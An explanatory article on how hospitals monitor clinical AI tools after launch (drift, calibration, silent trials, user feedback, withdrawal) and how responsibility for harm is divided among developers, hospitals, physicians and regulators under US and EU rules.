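Impact monitoring measures whether clinicians use the output and whether they or their patients benefit. Use is easier to measure than benefit, but still not easy. Cook and colleagues tried four measures at Mayo. Counting runs overstates use, because the software analyses every matching scan whether or not anyone looks at the result. Radiologists can read a result without clicking "accept" or "reject", so counting those clicks understates use. Counting orders for an algorithm can overstate or understate use. Counting mentions in radiologists'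 reports misses some use, because radiologists often use an improved image without mentioning it.

Stanford's plans specify who must act when a measure changes, and how. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the framework, gives the example of a model for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. A review found that measures of the care process had missed their targets. Retraining the model would not have solved this problem, but staff changed the workflow, and more patients then had the recommended tests.

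### A complete monitoring plan

A team should write its plan before launch, according to *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, and include the criteria for retiring the model. Take the ward alert from the earlier example, which pages a critical care nurse when a patient seems likely to need intensive care within 12 hours. Its plan might look like this:

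| Measure | Schedule | Responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time since the last score and last vital signs | Every few minutes, automatically | IT engineer on call | After two hours without new data, tell the nurse that alerts are down, rely on the ward's ordinary warning score and repair the feed |
| Share of values missing for each input | Daily | IT engineer | If it doubles, find the cause, and pause alerts if the scores are wrong |
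| Pages per night and share answered within 30 minutes | Weekly | Critical care nurse manager | If nurses answer fewer than 80% in time, add staff or raise the threshold |
| Nurses' reports and 20 randomly chosen pages | Monthly | Physician lead | Review any report of harm the same day, and suspend alerts if it could happen again |
| Mix of patients and inputs | Monthly | Data scientist | If the stability index (explained below) passes 0.25, check accuracy early |
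| Sensitivity, PPV, and actual against predicted deteriorations | Quarterly | Data scientist | If the actual number is outside 75–125% of the prediction, find the cause, then recalibrate and test silently |
| Sensitivity in each main patient group | Quarterly | Data scientist and physician lead | If a gap exceeds ten points twice running, review the missed patients and correct or restrict the model |
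| Time from deterioration to treatment, against wards without the alert | Yearly | Governance committee | If there is no improvement after two years, withdraw the model |
| Grounds for withdrawal: harm that no fix prevents, no benefit, or the end of vendor support | At every review, and immediately after serious harm | Committee chair | Switch off alerts, tell every ward, return to the ordinary score and check for missed deteriorations for three months |

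Most of the limits in this table are illustrative. The 75–125% band resembles one in OwnYourAI's summary, and *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* suggests the figures of 0.25 and ten points. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*. They found that the reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but that thresholds and corrective steps were poorly standardised.

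A limit that sounds strict can still produce many false alarms. Suppose that 50 patients in one language group and 450 other patients deteriorate between reviews, and the model's true detection rate is 80% for both groups. The measured rates would differ by more than ten points by chance in about one in 11 reviews. Monthly reviews would therefore produce at least one false alarm in most years, so the plan requires a second large gap before anyone changes the model.

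### Drift in the data and drift in the answers

The population stability index compares the current mix of patients with the mix at launch. For each category, an analyst calculates:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The index is the sum of these values. Suppose 20% of patients were under 40 at launch, 50% were between 40 and 69, and 30% were 70 or older. If the shares become 10%, 40% and 50%, the index is 0.19. That is below an alarm limit of 0.25, even though the oldest group's share has grown by two thirds.

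A higher index doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate, either. In their July 2026 review, El Arab and colleagues describe a study by Kore and colleagues that found clinically meaningful changes in imaging data but no obvious fall in overall performance. Subasri and colleagues found harmful changes, which they linked to patients' ages, the type of hospital, the source of admissions, new laboratory tests and the pandemic.

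Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, want hospitals to test separately for changes in data and for falls in performance. They favour methods that need few confirmed outcomes, because experts often have to review cases to confirm them.

Performance can itself change in a way that the most popular measure misses. Chi and colleagues, also in the July review, found that a model's calibration could get worse while its ability to rank patients stayed fairly stable. An invented example with 1,000 patients a year shows how:

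| Predicted risk | Patients | Events at launch | Events two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 15 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 33 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 78 |

The AUROC is 0.76 in both years, because patients with higher scores are still more likely to have the event. But the model now predicts 140 events when only 78 occur. If the hospital alerts staff to everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, the PPV falls from 27.5% to about 16%, and staff make roughly six calls instead of four for each true case.

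The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none). A lower score is better. In this example it improves from 0.10 to 0.07 because there are fewer events, and rare events are easier to predict on average. A hospital that watched only the AUROC and the Brier score would conclude that its model was doing well.

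If the model still ranks patients well by risk, the repair is simple. A data scientist converts each risk *p* to log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), adds the same constant to every patient's value and converts back. Here a constant of −0.75 turns the three predictions into about 2%, 11% and 32%, close to the new rates. Before applying this correction, the hospital should find out why events became rarer, since the alerts themselves may have prevented some of them.

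### What silent trials have found

A silent trial avoids that complication because clinicians never see the model's output. It can also reveal a bad model before it affects anyone. El Arab and colleagues report that Kwong and colleagues ran a model for children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, and found that it performed markedly worse in its first silent evaluation than tests on past records had led them to expect.

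Silent trials can be simple. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a system built by Stanford researchers that silently ran 12 models in the hospital's live record software. Each model made a prediction when a clinician clicked a particular button, so the researchers could test it at the moment somebody would have used it.

The most detailed silent study in the July review concerns blood cultures. Emergency physicians often order these tests to look for bacteria in the blood, but most come back negative, and contaminated samples can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. A team in Amsterdam built a model to identify patients who could safely skip the test. *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* reports an AUROC of 0.81 on test data and 0.76 when the model first ran live in the background.

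Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, then ran it silently for a year on 3,035 visits. They plotted its monthly results on control charts, which factories use to tell ordinary variation from a real change. A chart of this kind usually sets its limits at:

average ± 2.66 × average change from one month to the next

A point outside the limits suggests that something has changed. The share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its limits, probably because COVID-19 rules and treatment were changing. The model's AUROC, which averaged 0.78, and its Brier score of 0.10 stayed within theirs. Schinkel and colleagues concluded that the model was stable and needed no correction.

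That conclusion is reasonable for large changes, but smaller ones could easily have gone unnoticed. With about 250 visits a month and 13.4% of cultures positive, each monthly AUROC rested on about 34 positive patients. By a standard approximation, chance alone can shift such a figure by nearly 0.10 in either direction. The monthly values ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, about what one would expect if performance had never changed, but a real fall to 0.70 for a month or two would have looked much the same. Schinkel and colleagues also took the stable Brier score as a sign of good calibration, but that score alone can't establish calibration. A model that gave every patient the average risk of 13.4% would have scored about 0.12.

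A silent trial also can't show how clinicians will respond to the model's output. The Amsterdam team then planned a randomised trial, described in *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through machine learning*, because a model that predicts negative cultures well might still lead a physician to skip a culture the patient needed.

### What monitoring has found in live use

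Evidence from tools that clinicians are using is scarce. El Arab and colleagues screened 628 records for the July review and included 18 studies, only a few of which monitored a live system. The others were silent trials, simulations, tests on data from other hospitals, or studies of how hospitals organise oversight. The evidence from live systems came mostly from radiology and from wealthy countries, and no trial tested whether monitoring improves patients' health. The reviewers did not search preprints or hospitals' internal reports, so they may have missed some of what hospitals do.

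Cook and colleagues' account of monitoring at Mayo is among the most useful because it describes ordinary faults. The radiology team had 17 algorithms in use, which together ran more than 10,000 times a week. It had been releasing algorithms since 2019 but began monitoring them in earnest only in 2024. Staff now get automatic warnings of technical failures, look at trends every week and review each algorithm once a year with its users.

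Weekly run counts exposed the nerve-mapping fault and a similar one in an algorithm that outlines the prostate for radiotherapy. These counts work well for algorithms that run often. The nerve-mapping algorithm averages 29 runs a week, so a week with none is almost certainly a fault. Another of Mayo's algorithms averages three. If its runs occur at random, it will have about two or three weeks a year with no runs even when nothing is wrong, and staff could mistake a real failure for one of those weeks.

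Mayo traced a sudden rise in clicks to one new user, who wanted the results of a kidney stone algorithm but was also mistakenly clicking on body composition results. This could have put unwanted information in patients' records. Mayo corrected the user and improved its training material.

Monitoring also let Mayo estimate how much time one algorithm saved. The algorithm outlines arteries in the head and neck, and specialists correct the outline before making a 3D image. The median job took 19 minutes when the algorithm worked and 44 minutes when it failed. Some of the 25-minute difference may be because the scans it fails on are also harder for people.

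Rohren and colleagues used ChatGPT and radiologists' reports to monitor the results of software that detects bleeding inside the skull. People then adjudicated the results. According to El Arab and colleagues, false alarms varied with the scanner's manufacturer and with flaws in the images. The researchers also found a probable case of automation bias.

That case shows a weakness in comparing the software's results with radiologists' reports. If a radiologist accepts the software's mistake, the report will match the software's result and the comparison will not reveal the error. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* nevertheless reports that the method is fairly common because it is simple.

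One remedy is to have someone read a random sample without seeing the software's answer. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists do this with X-rays that an AI has passed as normal, because staff report too few incidents with medical devices for hospitals to rely on those reports. These checks take a lot of work when errors are rare. If the AI wrongly passes one X-ray in 200, a radiologist has to read about 600 for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

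Another approach is to check each answer as it appears. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a 2026 policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), proposes an "ensemble monitoring model" for brain-bleed detectors. A group of models reads the same scan, and disagreement among them suggests that a clinician should be less confident in the result. This check doesn't require a confirmed diagnosis, so it works immediately. But models trained on similar scans may all make the same mistake, which the check would then miss.

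### Tools that write text

Duke now runs Scout, a language-model assistant that answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record and links every claim to its source. Hospitals can't track this kind of assistant by AUROC. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a two-stage check, in which a first-pass screen flags possible errors and a person decides which are real before the team reports any. Human review keeps false alarms out of the error count, but to find missed errors, a hospital would also have to review some of the answers the screen passed.

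One language model may do dozens of jobs in a hospital, and checking each one separately would take a lot of work. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring the capabilities those jobs share, such as summarising. However, a model that summarises clinic visits well could still leave an essential drug out of a discharge letter.

### User feedback as evidence

Users can report faults that no one thought to measure. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied comments on Hyperscribe, which drafts updates to the patient's chart from the audio of a visit. One clinician complained that when a patient described her father's psychiatric problems, the software recorded them as hers. The developers found that their instructions to the model were vague about who was speaking. They rewrote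 the instructions and changed the speech-recognition service, after which such complaints became much less common.

Comments are a less reliable measure of how often a tool fails. Hyperscribe's users left 107 comments over about three months. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive remarks rose from 14% to 45%. Shah and colleagues, several of whom work for the company that makes Hyperscribe, take this as a sign that their process of finding and fixing faults was working.

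It may have been, and the speaker problem is a good example. But the company's own experiments raise doubts about how much its fixes achieved overall. The team tested seven versions on 823 cases, using criteria written by clinicians. The first version had a median score of 84.0%, and the next three, which changed instructions and data formats, scored between 83.3% and 83.9%. The score rose to 94.7% when the team switched to newer underlying models. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the models probably contributed more than the other changes. If users also received newer models during the autumn, some complaints would have stopped even if nobody had acted on their feedback.

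The people commenting may also have changed. Suppose 40 clinicians use a tool. Ten get poor notes and send two complaints each, and the other 30 send six compliments in total, so 77% of comments report errors. If eight of the ten unhappy clinicians then stop using the tool, the remaining two send four complaints and the share falls to 40%, although the software has not improved. Users may also stop reporting a fault they have learned to work around or have already reported.

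The percentages are shares of all comments, so they don't show how often notes drew complaints. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a count of self-driving car crashes means little without the number of miles driven. For Hyperscribe, the number needed is how many notes it produced. Ten complaints about 500 notes would be worse than 20 about 5,000, even if the ten made up a smaller share of all comments.

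A hospital could fix most of this cheaply. Each month, it could ask a random sample of users, including people who have stopped using the tool, about a random sample of their notes. It could then report errors per 1,000 notes, along with the version of the model that wrote them. Open comments would still be the best way to discover new kinds of error.

### How many hospitals monitor their models?

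*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after implementation in 2024. Most of those had no continuous check for drift, and 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA came with a plan for surveillance after launch. A hospital may still monitor a tool that came without a plan, but it has to work out how.

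Interviews suggest that what hospitals call monitoring is often minimal. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports that most institutions used improvised methods. One informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each model once a year. In a survey, a hospital with yearly checks and one with daily alerts would both count as monitoring their models.

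*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reports that none of the 12 studies in a review described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing a tool after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. The article does not name the review or say how the studies were chosen, so readers can't check the figure.

The figure doesn't support the headline, even if it is right. A study that ends at launch can't report what happened later, and the hospital may have had a committee that the researchers didn't mention. There are also clear counterexamples, since Mayo's radiologists and imaging specialists review its algorithms' output, and El Arab and colleagues describe a skin-lesion service in which consultants gave a second reading to catch missed cases. The claim is more believable as a criticism of what researchers publish, because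 Evans and colleagues likewise found that none of 32 frameworks recommended involving practitioners in monitoring.

### The cost for small hospitals

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. It adds that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Keyes and colleagues also say that cost is a difficulty for systems with fewer resources than Stanford.

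Computing for all seven versions of Hyperscribe cost about $25,000, or around $3,600 for each new version. Writing the criteria took 20 clinicians a total of 919 hours, roughly half a year of full-time work. The company can spread that expense over all its customers, but a hospital repeating the exercise for its own notes would have to cover it alone.

Small hospitals may also have too few cases to detect a decline in a model's performance quickly. If a model's sensitivity drops from 80% to 60%, a hospital needs about 36 patients with the condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A large hospital might see that many in a month, but one with three cases a month would need a year, even with a good data scientist.

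Sharing results would help with both problems. Twelve hospitals with three cases a month each could together detect the fall in a month, provided it affected all of them, as a faulty update from the vendor might. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* uses simulation to test a "federated" service, in which hospitals share only results and patients' records stay at each hospital. The American College of Radiology already runs a programme called Assess-AI to monitor how algorithms perform in practice, according to *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*. Pooling is less useful for a fault at one site, such as a renamed scan, but a simple count of runs can often catch such faults.

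### Withdrawing a model

Monitoring protects patients only if somebody can switch the model off. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommended that hospitals define failure in advance and plan how to remove a system safely, including if its supplier goes out of business.

Mayo formally retired the prostate algorithm after it stopped receiving scans. The team had learned that changes to the IT system meant scans could no longer reach the algorithm by the old route, and that another model was already available. Retiring it freed computing capacity and removed a source of confusion. The decision was easy because the model had a replacement and was no longer running. El Arab and colleagues found little evidence of how hospitals retire models in routine practice, and Mayo's case doesn't show how a hospital would handle a model that staff liked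 but that didn't help patients.

Many organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in 2025, which suggests that hospitals can be slow to give up a model even when a better version exists. A committee that switches off an alert may be blamed for the next missed case, while nobody has to answer for leaving it on. Staff may also depend on the tool, so a hospital that removes it needs to restore the old routine and make sure they remember it.

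The 2021 framework suggests a "sunset" clause for systems that nobody can monitor properly. Permission to use such a system would expire after a short period unless it passed a new evaluation. A hospital could apply the same rule to all its models. Anyone who wanted to keep the ward alert would then have to show every two years that it still helps. A useful tool could lapse because nobody had time to evaluate it, so the review would have to start months before the deadline.

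## Who is responsible for a clinical AI tool once it is in use?

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model that alerts staff when a patient's score passes 60%. In March, the laboratory gives its lactate test a new code. The model doesn't recognise the code, so it treats the results as missing and produces lower scores. In May, a woman arrives with a fever and confusion. The model scores her at 52%, so nobody gets an alert. With her lactate result, it would have scored her at 71%. The physician, who has 14 other patients, starts antibiotics six hours later than if there had been an alert, and the woman dies.

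Four parties could have made this less likely:

| Party | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the software handles missing data | Made the software warn staff when an expected test stops arriving |
| Hospital | Laboratory codes, monitoring and staffing | Retested the model after the change, or counted missing values every day |
| Physician | This patient's care | Suspected sepsis without an alert |
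| Regulator | The conditions for selling the software | Required the developer to test for such faults and report them |

How much responsibility each party should bear depends on what it knew. If the developer had told the hospital in writing to retest the model after any change of codes, the hospital bears more of it. The physician bears more if they could see the patient's blood pressure dropping. The regulator would not normally compensate the family, but its rules determine what the developer and the hospital had to do.

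The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, proposed a similar division in the autumn of 2026. Its proposal gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct duties, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA argues that physicians can't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when so much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control.

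### The moral crumple zone

An investigator would find the physician's delay first, because the chart records when the physician ordered antibiotics but not that the laboratory changed a code two months earlier. The hospital might therefore conclude that the physician failed to recognise sepsis, and require more training.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish, the anthropologist who studied Sepsis Watch, names this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who were used to automation suddenly had to take over in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused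 on the pilots' mistakes.

Wrongly blaming the physician is unfair and leaves other patients in danger. If the hospital only retrains that physician, the model will keep missing lactate results.

Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* covers a JAMA Health Forum brief arguing that physicians are in a "no-win" position because health systems expect them to rely on opaque tools while they remain fully accountable for the results.

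One reply is that clinicians have the final say and should answer for how they use the tool. Medical Economics quotes a speaker on an AMA panel who told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" when they use AI. This view is reasonable because the physician is often the only one of the four parties who can examine the patient, and someone who could never be blamed for accepting bad advice would have less reason to check it. The same speaker also concluded that the law should force developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

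This reply works better for bad advice than for a missed alert. A physician can reject a wrong recommendation, but has nothing to reject when the software gives no alert. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight that help explain the difference. In the real-time layer, a clinician corrects single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers or analysts review many outputs together and can retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces regulations and contracts. Only the systemic layer was likely to catch the lost lactate results. The physician should still be responsible for missing signs that a competent colleague would have noticed without any software, but not for failing to detect a fault in the data feed.

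### Following or ignoring advice in court

US malpractice law generally asks whether a physician gave the care that a reasonable colleague would have given. Price, Gerke and Cohen worked out what this means for AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

| The AI's advice | If the physician follows it | If the physician rejects it |
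|---|---|---|
| Usual care, and right | No harm | Harm, and probably liable |
| Usual care, but wrong for this patient | Harm, but probably not liable | No harm |
| Unusual care, and right | No harm | Harm, but probably not liable |
| Unusual care, and wrong | Harm, and probably liable | No harm |

A physician who wants to avoid lawsuits should therefore follow the AI only when it recommends what colleagues would do anyway. This is bad for patients, because advice that only confirms usual care adds little. The incentive may be temporary. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) raises the possibility that the standard of care will come to include AI, in which case ignoring a good model could count as negligence.

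Few court decisions address this question directly. Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* reproduces a 2023 ruling by the Alabama Supreme Court about a screening programme that compared test results with fixed protocols. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Clinic staff ran the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result normal or abnormal. It marked his heart ultrasound normal. One of the clinic's doctors later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before Sampson died. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy. He died about two weeks later of an inherited heart condition.

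His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. Her negligence claim against HeartWise failed for several reasons. She alleged that someone had misinterpreted the results, but interpreting them was the clinic's job. Her complaint did not include a claim that the programme was badly designed, and her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for using it on a man of 29 when it was built for people in their fifties. But the court revived her fraud claim against HeartWise, because there was substantial evidence that Sampson had relied on what the company said about its programme. It also revived the negligence claim against the clinic and doctors on procedural grounds, without deciding whether they were at fault.

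*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports only that the developer escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. The full ruling is less favourable to vendors, because a company that leaves decisions to clinicians may avoid blame for those decisions but still have to defend its advertising. The case is also weak evidence about AI, because the software applied fixed rules and the plaintiff never properly raised the question of its design.

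The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen points out in Medical Brief that patients may also be unable to get information about how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design or prove that the AI caused the harm. The parties may blame one another as well.

The missed alert shows how hard it can be to prove what caused a death. Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients like this woman die with prompt treatment and 26 die with a six-hour delay. The delay causes six extra deaths per 100 patients, so for any one of the 26 who died, the chance that the delay caused the death is 6 in 26, or about 23%. Civil courts usually require a plaintiff to show that the fault more likely than not caused the death, so all 26 families could lose. Some US states avoid this result by allowing claims for a lost chance of survival.

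### The liability shield that physicians want

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, it also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors. These proposals extend an earlier AMA policy, reported by Healthcare Dive, that developers are best placed to manage liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis".

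The AMA's June 2026 policy also insists that AI must support physicians' judgement and not replace it. The two demands are compatible if the shield covers only faults that a physician could not have found. In one of the AMA's examples, a recommendation rests on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to detect. But "used as intended" could cover much more, including a physician who accepts a wrong suggestion that the patient's symptoms plainly contradict. A law that protected that physician would weaken the main argument for leaving the decision with clinicians. A better test would be whether a competent physician, with the time and information available, would have noticed the error.

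### US rules

For developers, the first legal question is whether their software is a medical device. The 2016 exemption for decision support has four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
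- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that developers support that review by stating the software's purpose, its intended patients and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they used and how well it performed in studies. The output should show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. A proprietary or complex model can qualify if its developer provides enough of this information. Under these recommendations, the sepsis software in the example should have shown the physician that it had no lactate result.

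But the FDA considers any software intended for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for this review. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, including the tendency not to act when the software gives no prompt.

Under the guidance, for example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. If the same software predicts such a problem within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. Software that uses near-real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and prompt immediate care also remains a regulated device.

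Under this reading, most early sepsis alerts are devices, and Sepsis Watch would now be hard to fit into the exemption. But the guidance is not binding, and the law's four criteria don't include urgency, so a developer could argue that the FDA has added a condition of its own.

After a death like the one in the example, the manufacturer would have to report it if the tool counts as a medical device and may have contributed. Hospitals have reporting duties too. But someone first has to realise that the software was involved, which is less likely when the fault is that an alert never appeared.

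In September 2025 the FDA also asked the public how developers and hospitals should measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect drift. Bettelheim reports that by November 2026 the agency was considering whether such devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the agency to keep its current approach for devices that use generative AI, and opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. That is a fair objection to applying identical rules to every product, but a weak objection to monitoring a sepsis alert, because a faulty alert can lead to a patient's death.

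Much clinical AI falls outside the FDA's authority. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI TaskForce Summary Report and Recommendations 2026* (2026) finds no national policy on developing and adopting AI that is not a device, and considers the powers of other federal agencies inadequate. AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* describes two of the federal rules that do apply to such AI. Developers of certified record systems must disclose information about the AI tools they supply, and physicians must make "reasonable efforts" to avoid discrimination by the algorithms they use. In December 2025 the government proposed removing the disclosure requirement for AI tools, so a hospital that wants this information would be wise to require it in the contract.

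Accreditation puts some pressure on hospitals. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published joint guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its partner was the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and technology companies. They recommend that hospitals set up formal governance of AI, monitor its quality, train staff and report safety problems confidentially so that others can learn from them. A report about the lactate code could have warned other hospitals with the same model. The guidance was voluntary when it was published, but a patient's lawyer might still cite it to show what a careful hospital does.

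### EU rules and their postponement

The EU's AI Act divides these duties more explicitly. For high-risk systems, the provider (usually the developer) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14), and must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life. The deployer, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to carry it out. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it finds a serious risk, stop using the system and inform the provider.

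These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, including many medical devices. Device makers in the EU must already monitor their products after sale, so patients still have some protection during the delay. The delay matters more for hospitals, because the Act's duties for deployers would have given them a clearer legal reason to check how staff use a tool.

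### Reducing physician review in Utah

A pilot in Utah goes beyond decision support by letting an AI make the decision. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the state has allowed an AI from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, starting on 5 October. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

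| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

Reducing review in stages is sensible when mistakes are mild and reversible, and it gives the state evidence before each step. But reviewing 100 patients can reveal only common errors. If the AI made a harmful choice for one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of no such case among the first 100. By the 500th patient, that chance would be under 1%, though the reviewing physicians would still have to recognise the error. If the AI made a harmful choice for one patient in 2,000, physicians would probably see no case before moving to weekly samples.

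The physician's role in any lawsuit also changes at each stage. In the first stage, a physician has approved the prescription and could take the blame for the AI's error. In the last, no physician has seen most of the prescriptions, so neither the company nor the state can argue that a doctor made the final decision.

### What vendors owe after launch

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance, because flaws in opaque software are hard to find from outside. Dyrda (2026), in *‘AI is a living organism’*, discusses the same subject with physician executives at Endeavor Health and Johns Hopkins. The title's comparison of AI to a living organism is apt because models drift.

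Contracts often move responsibility in the other direction. In an indemnification clause, one party promises to cover another's losses if someone sues. Suppose a court awards the woman's family $2 million and holds the vendor responsible for 50%, the hospital for 40% and the physician for 10%. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it pays both shares, or $1.8 million, and the vendor pays nothing. The vendor then has less financial reason to fix the software. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework targets these clauses.

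Even under a fair contract, the hospital would have duties of its own. The health care lawyer Alaap Shah argues in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026) that hospitals can't outsource responsibility for AI to their vendors. They also can't avoid much of the work of maintaining it. Diaz (2026), in *Mayo AI chief*, reports that the Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer found that maintaining clinical AI cost far more than expected.

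A reasonable contract would assign each task to whoever has the information to do it. The vendor knows when it changes the model and can compare many customers, so it should announce updates in advance, tell every hospital about a fault found at one, and let customers return to an earlier version. The hospital knows when its own laboratory, staffing or patients change, so it should tell the vendor and retest the model. In the example, the vendor might have noticed in March that one customer's scores had dropped, but only the hospital knew that the laboratory had just changed a code.
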